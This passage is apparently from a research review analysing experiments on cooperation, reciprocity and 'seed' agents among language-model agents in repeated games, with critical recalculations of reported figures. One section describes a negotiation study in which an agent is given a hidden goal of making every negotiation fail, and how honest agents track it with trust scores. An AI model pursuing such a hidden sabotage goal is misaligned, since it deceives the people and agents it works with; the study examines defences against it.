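*The Memory Curse* rejects growing suspicion as the explanation for these declines in its abstract, but reports a rising "Paranoia Ratio" in a figure caption. These claims are compatible because the ratio is the number of defensive words divided by the total number of defensive and cooperative words. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, defensive words fell slightly between 2 and 80 visible rounds, from 14.4 to 12.9 per thousand. Cooperative words fell much further, from 35.6 to 15.3, which raised the ratio. Among the five models analysed, only Llama-4-Scout used more defensive words with the longer history, and the increase was 7%.

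Word counts are a crude measure of suspicion. "Defection" counts as defensive even when a model is only describing the last round, and "optimal" counts as cooperative. By round 500 of one game, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was just a copy of the previous round's record, followed by another defection. The model looks more like it was continuing a pattern than retaliating for earlier defections.

Liu and colleagues instead emphasise the loss of forward-looking reasoning, such as references to future rounds or reputation. With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matched words in the combinations that kept cooperating and 34% in the others. But this difference could be a result of cooperating, because the list of terms includes "maintain cooperation", which a model is likely to write whenever there is cooperation to maintain.

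To test whether this reasoning causes cooperation, Liu and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. Cooperation also rose in the three games not in the training examples, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

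This is strong evidence that training can prevent the decline, but weaker evidence about why. Liu and colleagues chose the examples for their forward-looking reasoning, but 98% of examples with that reasoning ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned the cooperative moves rather than the reasoning. Training a second model on cooperative moves without the reasoning would help separate the two explanations. The fine-tuned model also played with copies of itself, so the results don't show whether it would reciprocate or cooperate unconditionally as a seed.

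In the last test, the models chose their moves without writing any reasoning first. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned. Liu and colleagues highlight, for each model, the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most, which makes the effect look more uniform than it was. Across all 28 combinations, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and the same in 7, and some of the differences were small. Gemma's cooperation in the public goods game was 53% with reasoning and zero without it. The decline doesn't require reasoning, since GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game still fell from 91% to 2% without it.

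Without reasoning, Gemma cooperated 79% of the time in the public goods game when the history length was three rounds, but never cooperated at any other length. The 79% is close to its result with reasoning, and similar jumps appear at three rounds in other games. Some of the three-round runs may have included reasoning by mistake, but this wouldn't affect the comparison at 80 rounds.

### Responding to partners but not to the stakes

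Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found much steadier behaviour in five commercially deployed models. They chose models that a company might plausibly run in large numbers, so these too are mostly not the most capable available. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units (20 each if shared equally), everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys all savings with a known probability. When that probability is below 50%, the group does best on average by contributing nothing.

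In groups of identical models, four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and the money could achieve nothing. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk to 0.3 units, so the amount it gave depended on how the prompt described the goal. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but this hardly changed how they played.

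The models did respond to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted players and measured its total contribution:

| Model | Partners always contribute 0 | Partners always contribute 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across games with partners who contributed fixed amounts. The risk level and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. These agents therefore adapted to other players but not to the incentives, which makes the paper's title slightly too strong.

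The first three models in the table contributed less than their usual 20 units to selfish partners, and also less to generous ones, so they were not simply reciprocating. Giving less to generous partners was sensible, because five partners contributing 4 units each per round reach the target by themselves after six rounds. But it means that in a task with a fixed target, generous agents added to a group could replace other agents' effort instead of encouraging more of it. In mixed groups, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when the other five agents were Grok, which contributes heavily.

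A single unreliable agent could also make a cooperative group fail without changing how the other members behaved. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the Gemini agents had contributed exactly their equal shares, so the group fell short.

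Huynh and colleagues calculated which model would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. Within a group, the player who contributes less earns more. In a population of six, copying therefore favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk only 47% of the resulting groups reached the target, compared with 76% if each model were equally common. In a population of 30 with random groups, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents in groups that reached the target could earn more than agents in groups that missed it.

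These results may be compatible with *The Memory Curse*. Defections have less time to build up in ten rounds, and a target of 120 makes contributing 2 each round an obvious rule. A repeated trust game has no such rule, so the models may rely more on the record of past rounds.

### The same average as people, but a different rule

To predict what a seed would do to a group, you need to know what rule agents follow when they respond to partners, not just that they respond. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared nine open models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on the same networks. On one network, each of 625 agents had four neighbours and chose a single move for all of them. The agents saw only what happened in the previous round, and the prompt called the moves "green" and "brown"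 to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

The models' levels of cooperation varied widely. A version of Llama 4 matched people most closely. Its cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as people's had, and averaged 29%, compared with 37% for people. This appears to be the same Llama 4 Scout that cooperated in every round of Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Memory can't explain the difference, since the model also cooperated fully in that game when it saw only one past round. The prompts and payoffs differed, and an agent with four neighbours can't punish one without punishing the others.

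The Llama agents matched people's individual behaviour much less well. The standard deviation in how often individuals cooperated was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among the agents. After cooperating, people were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. The agents' probability of cooperating again differed from people's by about 39 percentage points on average. After defecting, the agents' probability of cooperating changed in the opposite direction from people's when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

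Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that moved at random, in case some people had played without a strategy. This brought some results closer to the human data, but the agents still responded to their neighbours differently from people. A simulation could therefore match how often people cooperate and still wrongly predict the effect of adding cooperators.

### Carrying trust into the next negotiation

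An agent may also need to remember a partner across separate tasks. In Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues' *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), five agents negotiated 20 different projects in a row, and one agent had the hidden goal of making every negotiation fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, and every project had a deal acceptable to all four honest agents. The agents couldn't see earlier transcripts and carried over only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others.

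Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of setting the scores. An agent could choose its own criteria, follow a fixed list of criteria, or report good and bad behaviour to a formula that calculated the score. Leaving aside how the formula discounts older evidence and adjusts the counts, it is:

trust = (good observations + 1) ÷ (good observations + bad observations + 2)

An unknown partner therefore starts at 0.5, and three good observations and one bad one would raise its score to about 0.67.

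The main results are for Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, which again were not frontier models by the time of the study. By the fifth negotiation, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. They were also more willing to accept proposals from agents they trusted. But agents with trust scores didn't reach significantly more agreements than agents with no trust information.

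Grok improved when the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes. In the negotiations with one hard bargainer and three more flexible honest parties, agreement rose from 45.5% without trust scores to as much as 68.5%. To test whether the explanation helped agents use the scores better, rather than form better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave it to agents using scores that earlier agents had formed without it. Agreement was 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points higher than among the earlier agents. The explanation did not help in this way when every score stayed at 0.5. Gemini identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok with some methods but gained much less from the scores.

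Some failures happened because honest agents misjudged whose votes a deal needed. An honest agent would expect the saboteur to reject a deal, conclude that the deal would fail, and vote against it too. But the deal could have passed without the saboteur's vote, and it failed because the honest agent rejected it. Earning trust may therefore not be enough for a seed. Other agents also have to understand that they can cooperate with it even when someone else won't.

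### Whether tone spreads

There is very little direct evidence on whether a hostile or warm message from one language-model agent changes how another behaves later. The agents in the three experiments on social dilemmas saw moves and payoffs but no messages. Sarker and colleagues' negotiators explained their proposals and votes publicly, but the experiment didn't vary the tone of their explanations. When Huynh and colleagues replaced words such as "disaster" and "must" in the instructions with neutral ones, most models' contributions at low and high risk barely changed, but a model may react differently to an insult from a partner.

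The apology experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues comes closer, but it left the choice to apologise to the models. Events in the previous round could have caused both an apology and the cooperation after it, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of receiving an apology.

A better test would keep the partner's moves and payoffs the same and vary only its messages, making them hostile, neutral or warm. The agent receiving the messages would then play with the same partner again and also with a stranger. If hostile messages made the agent defect against the stranger too, that would be evidence that aggression can spread through words alone.

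## Experiments that place cooperative agents among language-model agents

A cooperative agent that can talk can influence other agents by arguing for cooperation as well as by cooperating. One such agent did both and raised its team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%, but some of that rise may come from its own vote rather than from changes in the other agents' behaviour.

### A seed trained to argue

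Hsing and colleagues used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The game lasts ten rounds, and payoffs are multiplied by three in round 5, by five in round 8 and by ten in round 10, so defecting is most tempting late in the game. Before each choice, team members speak in turn, so later speakers can respond to earlier ones, and then vote. In the next round, they see the previous outcome but none of the previous discussion.

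The untrained agents were copies of Qwen3-14B, a small open model that had scored worst of seven in a preliminary comparison. The best scorer, a larger model called Kimi-K2, generated the seed's training material, 300,000 short speeches from 10,000 simulated games. It was told to respond to earlier speakers, argue from the welfare of both teams and keep cooperating even after being exploited. Hsing and colleagues removed speeches that argued for retaliation and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B on the rest. The seed is therefore close to an unconditional cooperator that has also been trained to persuade others.

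The 62.2% comes from three versions of the game that the seed had not seen in training: an abstract one, a trade dispute and a dispute over shared computer chips. Adding more seeds raised cooperation further, up to 95.6%.

These teammates may have been easy to persuade. In the trade and chip stories, every agent had instructions to maximise the combined result of both sides. The stated goal in the abstract game was "MAXIMUM TOTAL POINTS", which an agent could read the same way. A team that cooperates raises the combined score by 6 whatever the other team does, so an agent trying to maximise that score faces no dilemma. The seed therefore mainly had to remind its teammates of their instructions, although those in the trade story also included a warning against being the "sucker". Agents whose owners have told them to look after their own side might be much harder to persuade, and the open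 populations that motivate the research contain many such agents.

According to an appendix, the opposing team always defected in the main experiments. If so, each time the seed won the vote, its own team lost 6 points instead of 3, and the opponents gained 6 instead of losing 3. This improved the combined score, but the owner of the seed's team might not consider it a success.

### How much the vote explains

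A rough calculation can separate the effect of a cooperative agent's own vote from its effect on its teammates. Suppose the untrained agents vote independently. For a majority of five to favour cooperation 24.8% of the time, each agent must vote for it about 36% of the time. If an agent that always votes for cooperation replaces one of the five, only two of the other four need to agree, so the team cooperates 45% of the time even if those four vote as before. For the team to reach 62%, each of the four must vote for cooperation about 46% of the time. On this estimate, each teammate becomes about 10 percentage points more likely to vote for cooperation, much less than the 37-point rise in the team's decisions.

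Hsing and colleagues also put the Qwen seed into teams of two other models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, and tested a defecting seed among LLaMA agents. The middle column of this table applies the same calculation to each case:

| Teammates and seed | No seed | If only the seed's vote changed | Observed with one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, cooperative seed | 25% | 45% | 62% |
| LLaMA, cooperative seed | 65% | 80% | 92% |
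| Mistral, cooperative seed | 41% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaMA, defecting seed | 62% | 42% | 13% |

The vote could explain nearly all of the rise among Mistral agents, but less of the change in the other teams. The middle column probably overstates the vote's effect because copies of one model tend to vote alike just after hearing the same discussion, which makes a single vote less likely to decide the outcome.

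In the abstract game, a cooperative seed raised the LLaMA agents' cooperation from 62% to 90%, while a defecting seed cut it from 62% to 13%. The fall was larger than the rise (49 points against 28), but cooperation also had further to fall. The cooperative seed closed about three quarters of the gap to full cooperation, and the defecting seed closed about four fifths of the gap to none. This suggests that seeds can influence a group about equally well in either direction, which is a problem for a designer who can't stop other people from placing their own.

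### The seed that could not argue

To isolate the effect of argument, Hsing and colleagues muted the seeds. A muted seed still announced and cast its vote but gave no reasons. With one seed, cooperation in this test was 66% in the normal condition and 38% in the muted one. At face value, announcing and casting the vote raised cooperation by about 13 points over the 24.8% seen without seeds, and the arguments added another 28 points.

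The figures for muted seeds have a problem when a team contains three or four of them. Three muted seeds outvote their two teammates, so their team should cooperate nearly always, but the reported cooperation rate is 50% with either three or four.

The reported scores suggest that the muted rates are averages over both teams. In this game the combined score depends on the two teams' average cooperation rate. An average of 50% gives a combined score of 0, and 38% gives roughly −36. Hsing and colleagues report scores of 0 and −31 for those two cases. With three or more seeds, the seeded team apparently always cooperated and its opponent always defected. If the opponent also always defected in the games with one muted seed, the seeded team must have cooperated in about 76% of rounds.

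That would be higher than the 66% for a seed that could argue. The normal figures can't be averages of the same kind, because four talking seeds reached 98%. That would be impossible if half of the average came from a team that always defects. The figures for the two conditions don't seem to measure the same thing, so the drop to 38% is not reliable evidence that argument matters.

Other results give it some support. With one seed present, Hsing and colleagues counted 61 changes of vote toward cooperation among the untrained agents and 28 toward defection. With four seeds, they counted 37 toward cooperation and none toward defection. They don't give these counts for teams without a seed, where agents also hear each other's arguments and may change their minds.

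Hsing and colleagues also replaced the trained seed with larger models instructed to cooperate. Kimi-K2 was less effective than the small seed trained on its own speeches. If both voted for cooperation equally often, the difference must come from their speeches. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the trained seed only when it wasn't given the cooperative instructions. Hsing and colleagues argue that a prompt can't supply the skill of persuasion, which seems to hold for Kimi-K2 but not for Gemini.

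### After the seeds leave

The removal test began once a team had reached stable, high cooperation. Hsing and colleagues then replaced all its seeds with untrained agents.

| Seeds removed | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 82.5% |

All three groups of teams kept cooperating far more than teams that never had a seed, which cooperated 24.8% of the time, but the comparison is not fair. Teams with one seed normally cooperated about 62% of the time, so those that started the test at 92.6% were unusually cooperative. Some may have been playing a version of the game in which untrained agents cooperate anyway. For example, cooperation barely fell in a story about sharing vaccines, where unmodified Qwen teams had already scored 138 out of a possible 150 in the preliminary comparison (apparently with a prompt that encouraged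 cooperation). It fell more steeply in the abstract game and in a story about an election.

Hsing and colleagues describe the remaining cooperation as a partly internalised norm. But the agents' weights did not change and they saw only the outcome of the preceding round, so an agent that had spent several rounds with a seed was in the same position as the newcomer that replaced the seed. This may explain why teams with three newcomers kept more of their cooperation than teams with one, which would be odd if the veterans had learned something the newcomers lacked.

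Cooperation probably persisted because a team that sees it has just cooperated is likely to cooperate again. Liu and colleagues' models behaved similarly when they were shown invented rounds of cooperation. A team could keep cooperating this way for a long time, but one round of defection would replace the record of cooperation that it was responding to.

### Larger teams

With ten or fifteen agents, one vote matters much less, so a large effect would be better evidence of spillover. Hsing and colleagues ran each team size five times in the trade and chip stories. Each cell gives the cooperation rate in the trade story and then in the chip story:

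| Seeds | 5 agents | 10 agents | 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32%, 78% | 40%, 42% | 52%, 60% |
| 1 | 36%, 80% | 98%, 100% | 100%, 98% |
| 2 | 72%, 88% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

A single seed seems to convert a whole team of fifteen. Hsing and colleagues explain that every member hears each speech, and those it convinces can repeat the argument. But they also say the large teams need 20% seeds, which would be three agents in a team of fifteen. The rows may therefore represent steps of 20% instead of single agents.

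The results for five agents are harder to reconcile with the rest of the study. One seed raised cooperation by only 4 points in the trade story and 2 in the chip story, less than its vote alone should have added. The unseeded rates also don't match the main experiment, where the three stories averaged 24.8%. Those three rates add up to about 74%, but here the rates for just two of the stories add up to 110%, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. Five-agent teams made up entirely of seeds cooperated only 92% and 90% of the time, less than the larger teams with a single seed. The large-team result is potentially the most important in the study, but I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

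### When agents meet in pairs

In the Sugarscape simulation, two neighbours talk, one proposes a trade of sugar for spice, and each decides whether to honour the deal. There is no team vote or audience, so an added cooperative agent has to influence the others one at a time.

In this simulation, Hsing and colleagues compared a population of 100 trained agents with a population of 100 untrained ones, all instructed to maximise their own advantage. The best-known result is the trade success rate, which was 91.5% in the trained population and 21.6% in the untrained one. Starvation was avoided by 85% of the trained agents and 13% of the untrained. The effects of training evidently carry over to a new game and persist despite selfish instructions. But every agent in the trained population had received the training, so the result doesn't show that adding trained agents can change the behaviour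 of untrained ones.

Separate runs did test seeding. They mixed trained agents that had altruistic instructions with untrained agents that started with no particular values. The table shows how often encounters ended in a completed trade:

| Share of seeds | Seed with neutral agent | Two neutral agents | Two neutral agents, steps 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 82.9% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
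| 40% | 78.4% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 76.1% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Neutral agents traded readily with seeds from the start, but this did not make them trade much more with each other. Their success rate with other neutral agents barely changed until half the population were seeds, and then it rose by only 3.4 points over the whole game. Late in the game, it was lower with 20% seeds than with none. The population's average does not show this.

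The rise to 55.3% at the end of the runs with 50% seeds is more encouraging but less certain than the other figures. At the start of those runs, only about a quarter of random encounters would be between two neutral agents, compared with nearly two thirds when seeds make up 20%. Many agents had also starved by the end, and the survivors may have been better traders from the start. The runs don't show whether the seeds needed their training, because there was no comparison group of untrained agents with the same altruistic instructions.

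Hsing and colleagues attribute the threshold to the agents' early experiences. Neutral agents that completed at most five trades rated cooperation one point lower by the end, on a scale from 1 to 5, while those that completed more than twenty rated it 0.75 higher. In their account, an agent whose first offers are refused becomes pessimistic and then refuses other agents' offers. This is plausible, and it resembles the way unlucky early rounds lead simple learners to defect. But agents may also have traded less because they valued cooperation less.

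The numbers also don't quite fit this account. Each agent has an altruism score, which rises by 0.07 on average after a completed trade and falls by 0.03 after a refused one, so it should rise once more than 30% of encounters end in a trade. Neutral agents already traded more often than that without any seeds, yet Hsing and colleagues report that the neutral agents' scores rose only when half of the population were seeds. Perhaps other events, such as broken deals, lowered the scores further.

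They conclude that seeds need to make up 20% of a population when everyone hears them and 50% when agents meet in pairs. Reach probably matters, because every member of a team hears a speech before any of them votes, while a neutral agent in Sugarscape might have several bad encounters before it meets its first seed. But the two settings also differ in how agents' decisions affect the outcome. In the team game, a seed can change the outcome by winning over one or two undecided teammates. In Sugarscape, every neutral agent decides for itself, so changing a few of them changes only the trades they take part in. The gap between 20% and 50% therefore combines the effect of reach with the effect of majority voting.

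### Seeds that retaliate briefly

Seeds in pairwise games might do better if they also gave their partners a reason to cooperate. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested such seeds in *SODE* with five open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and two are ordinary instruction-tuned models.

The first experiment measured how each model responds to different partners in 30-round prisoner's dilemmas. The partners played four fixed strategies of the kind Press and Dyson discovered, two generous and two extortionate. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with the generous partners, and 93 points less after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Llama-3.1-8B cooperated 12 points more with the extortionate partners, and 28 points more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

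In a long match, full cooperation is the best reply to an extortioner whose strategy is fixed. Llama's behaviour is therefore not a weakness under the game's payoffs, although Jung and colleagues treat it as one and call it passive compliance.

Qwen's written reasoning shows why it often defected. It estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate and then worked out that defecting would earn more in that round. This is the mistake that simple Q-learners make. A one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total raised Qwen's 53-point difference to 80 points. It did nothing for Llama. (A summary table in the paper makes the reminder look more powerful, because it sets Qwen's 80 points beside a 29-point average for all three reasoning models.)

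The models also responded to reputation. In single-round games with strangers, reasoning models cooperated 53 points more with partners who had a good record than with those who had a bad one, and instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 points more. A seed with a good record could therefore get cooperation from agents that have never met it. But when their own move was private, reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect record than against those with a slightly worse one, so a perfect record may also attract exploitation.

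### Societies of five

For the seeding test, Jung and colleagues built societies of five copies of one model, following an earlier experiment with people. In each episode, every pair played ten rounds. The agents knew the number of rounds and could see past episodes, but not who had played in them. None, two or all five of the agents were seeds, prompted to be "resilient cooperators", a type of forgiving reciprocator. The prompt told them to cooperate by default, answer a defection with something mild such as one round of defection, then try cooperating again, and not to defect just because the match was ending.

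An appendix compares the ordinary agents in societies with two seeds to the ordinary agents in societies with none. This is a direct measure of spillover. The table puts it next to each model's response to the fixed strategies:

| Model | Extra cooperation with generous partners | Change in ordinary agents' cooperation with two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +53 points | +14.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +33 | +11.8 |
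| Gemma-3-12B | +7 | −8.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +2 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12 | −11.5 |

The same seeds made some models more cooperative and others less. The pooled change was +9.0 points for the reasoning models and −10.1 for the instruction-tuned ones, but how strongly a model responds to its partners seems to predict the seeds' effect better than its group does. Olmo, a reasoning model, hardly distinguished between partners, and the seeds hardly affected it. Five models are too few to establish the pattern, but a designer could easily test how a population's agents respond to generous and exploitative partners before adding any seeds.

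The seeds' rule may explain why they were not more effective. If a seed follows its instructions literally, a partner that always defects earns 5 when the seed cooperates and 1 when it retaliates, in alternating rounds. Over ten rounds this adds up to 30, the same as ten rounds of mutual cooperation. If the seed overlooks even one defection as a mistake, which its prompt also encourages, defecting earns more. The gains among Qwen and DeepSeek agents therefore probably came from how they read the record, not from any real advantage to cooperating. Retaliating for two or three rounds would give partners a clearer incentive to cooperate, but conflicts after real mistakes would last longer.

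Jung and colleagues' figures combine matches against seeds with matches between ordinary agents, so it is also unclear whom the ordinary agents treated better. In a society with two seeds, an ordinary agent plays two of its four matches against seeds. If it cooperated more only in those matches, Qwen's average rise of 14 points would mean a rise of about 28 points toward seeds and none toward other ordinary agents, which would repeat the Sugarscape pattern. But agents in these societies can't tell at the start of a match whether they are facing a seed, so a more cooperative record could make them cooperate more with everyone in the first round.

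The ordinary agents also influenced the seeds. In every model, the resilient cooperators cooperated less in the mixed societies than when everyone had the same prompt. The difference was 3.5 points for Qwen, 19 for DeepSeek and 23.5 for Gemma. Some of that drop is retaliation they were prompted to carry out, but a prompt only loosely controls a seed's behaviour. A designer who relies on a prompt should check that the seeds still cooperate after meeting a few defectors.

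### Altruists at a shared lake

A cooperative agent added to a group could matter more through its influence on the group's rules than through its dealings with single partners. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied societies that make such rules. Their agents fish from one lake without being told how the fish stock responds to fishing. In every round, each agent chooses how hard to fish, eats a fixed amount and may pay to punish another agent. The agents see how much effort others put in and how well they have done. They then revise their written strategies, propose community policies and vote for one, which everybody sees in the next round.

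None, half or all of the agents began as altruists, with a strategy such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". The others began with one such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The agents differed only in this starting strategy, and all of them could rewrite it after the first round. Nothing kept the altruists altruistic, so they are weaker seeds than any of those above.

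Gupta and colleagues measured how many rounds a society lasted, up to 50, before the fish stock collapsed or the first agent starved. They tested seven models, with ten runs for each combination of model, starting mix and lake. The share of altruists explained only about 2% of the variation in survival, both in a lake where fish multiplied slowly and in one where they multiplied quickly. The effect was statistically significant where fish multiplied quickly (p = 0.030) but not where they multiplied slowly (p = 0.106). The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in the lake where fish multiplied quickly.

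Whether altruists helped depended on the model and the lake. In the slow-growing lake, societies of larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when the agents began as altruists, while societies of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting strategies. In the fast-growing lake, societies of smaller models often lasted longer when the agents began selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved while plenty of fish remained. Restraint helps only up to a point in this game, so the number of restrained agents is a poor measure of how well the group is doing.

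Voting seems to have mattered more than the altruists. Societies lasted 16 rounds on average when agents could neither see how others were doing nor vote on a policy. When agents could vote but not learn from others' results, societies lasted 27 rounds on average, and those that began entirely selfish lasted 38. A shared policy reaches every agent at once, as a speech does in the Red-Black Game, and selfish agents that see the fish stock falling have their own reasons to vote for limits. A designer who can add a few cooperative agents might therefore do more by having them propose good policies than by having them fish less, though the experiment did not try this.

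Gupta and colleagues report survival only for whole societies, so the results can't show whether the initially selfish agents became more restrained around altruists. Altruists also made up at least half of every society that included them, far more than a designer could usually place.

### Comparing the seeded groups

The experiments measured different things, which limits how far their results can support or contradict each other:

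| Setting | Shares of seeds | Change in the other agents | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Black Game, teams of five | 20% and up | Roughly 10 points more cooperative votes with one seed among Qwen agents (estimate) | 64% to 83% cooperation |
| Sugarscape | 20%, 40%, 50% | More trade with each other only at 50% | No test |
| Societies of five | 40%, 100% | From −11.5 to +14.2 points, depending on the model | No test |
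| Shared lake | 50%, 100% | No separate figures | No test |

Among agents that decide for themselves, only the Sugarscape runs show a possible critical mass, between 40% and 50%. Jung and colleagues tested only one mixed society, in which two of the five agents were seeds. One seed might have done nearly as well with Qwen. Adding seeds made Llama's ordinary agents cooperate less, so there might be no number of seeds that is enough for that model.

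The settings could also differ in how well the seeds' effect persists after the seeds are removed, because their agents retain different information. Sugarscape agents have a lasting memory, so a neutral agent that had come to trust others could stay trusting after the seeds were gone. The ordinary agents in Jung and colleagues' societies keep a record of all past episodes. That record would still contain many cooperative rounds just after the seeds were removed, but a growing share of it would come from the ordinary agents' own play as new episodes accumulated.

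## Large simulated populations of language-model agents

A population can become more aggressive even if none of its agents learn. If people notice that aggressive agents earn more and switch to them, aggression spreads by copying, as in replicator dynamics. Several studies simulate this with strategies written by language models, mostly varying the initial share of cooperative agents. These initial cooperators are weaker than seeds because copies of more successful agents can replace them at any time.

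### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. ChatGPT-4o turned them into computer programs, which played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. They repeated this with three kinds of prompt: a direct request, a request followed by self-criticism and a rewrite, and a story that disguised the game as something like a trade negotiation.

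The neutral strategies were almost the same as the cooperative ones. Both usually began by cooperating and then played something close to tit for tat. A "balanced" population, with four players of each attitude, therefore contains eight reciprocators and four aggressors.

Each player has an attitude and draws one of the 25 matching strategies at random before every match. The population then changes through a *Moran process*:

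1. Every player plays a match against every other player, and its score is its total payoff.
2. The process picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its score.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, whatever that player's score.
4. These steps repeat until all players have the same attitude.

### One run, and why the starting mix matters

In Willis and colleagues' illustrative run, the population starts with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. The neutral players die out first. After 29 steps all twelve players are aggressive, and they stay that way because an attitude that has died out can't return.

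The run could easily have gone the other way. These are the average payoffs per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies with the direct prompt:

| | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| **Neutral** | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| **Aggressive** | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

In a population of eight aggressors, two cooperators and two neutral players, aggressors and cooperators both earn an average of 1.94. Each aggressor meets seven other aggressors, two cooperators and two neutral players, while each cooperator meets eight aggressors, one other cooperator and two neutral players. The number of aggressors is therefore as likely to rise as to fall at the first step. If it rises to nine, aggressors earn more than the others and will probably keep spreading. If it falls to seven, the others earn more. The threshold is therefore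 eight aggressors out of twelve, which puts the critical mass of reciprocators at about a third of the population.

The results fit this calculation. From that start, 66% of 100 runs ended with an aggressive population, the share expected if payoffs made no difference. From the balanced start, where a cooperative player averages 2.47 and an aggressive one 2.08, only 14% of runs did.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies were less effective. When runs started with eight aggressive agents, these strategies averaged 1.51, compared with 1.84 for its cooperative strategies, and took over the population in 36% of runs. The number of cooperative agents needed to make a population cooperative therefore depends partly on how well the aggressive agents exploit others.

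The process ends when one attitude remains, so it doesn't test whether a cooperative population would resist newcomers. The payoffs suggest that a cooperative population of ChatGPT-4o agents would, because a single aggressor among eleven cooperators would average 2.09, compared with 2.87 for the cooperators.

### What mistakes do

Willis and colleagues also ran the process with a 10% chance that each move would flip to its opposite. Aggressive takeovers became more common in eleven of the twelve comparisons. They attribute this to mistakes hiding aggression, since a player can't tell whether a partner defected deliberately.

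The payoffs suggest another explanation, that mistakes make the outcome depend more on chance. When populations using the strategies that ChatGPT-4o had criticised and rewritten again started with eight aggressors, cooperative players earned about 13% more than aggressive ones without mistakes. With mistakes they earned only about 6% more, because reciprocators accidentally retaliated against each other. Aggressive takeovers rose from 49% to 63%, close to the 67% that random copying would produce. In a population of twelve, chance often outweighs a small advantage in earnings.

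### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study prompted each model in three ways and ran each of the twelve combinations 500 times from each of four starting conditions. With a balanced mix and no mistakes, the most frequent outcome was a cooperative population in ten combinations and a neutral one in the other two.

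That count covers only the most favourable of the four conditions. Since cooperative and neutral players behave so similarly, the share of runs that ended in aggression is also more informative:

| Starting condition | Aggressive players at the start | Runs ending in aggression | Combinations where aggression was the most frequent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 33% | 2–27% | 0 of 12 |
| Balanced, with mistakes | 33% | 14–40% | 3 of 12 |
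| Aggressive majority | 67% | 12–65% | 7 of 12 |
| Aggressive majority, with mistakes | 67% | 52–77% | 12 of 12 |

Without mistakes, aggressive players always won less often than their starting share would predict. With mistakes and an aggressive majority, they won more often than that share would predict in three combinations. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two, but the reported figures include a third at 70%. Under those conditions, cooperative players who made up a third of the population usually failed to take over.

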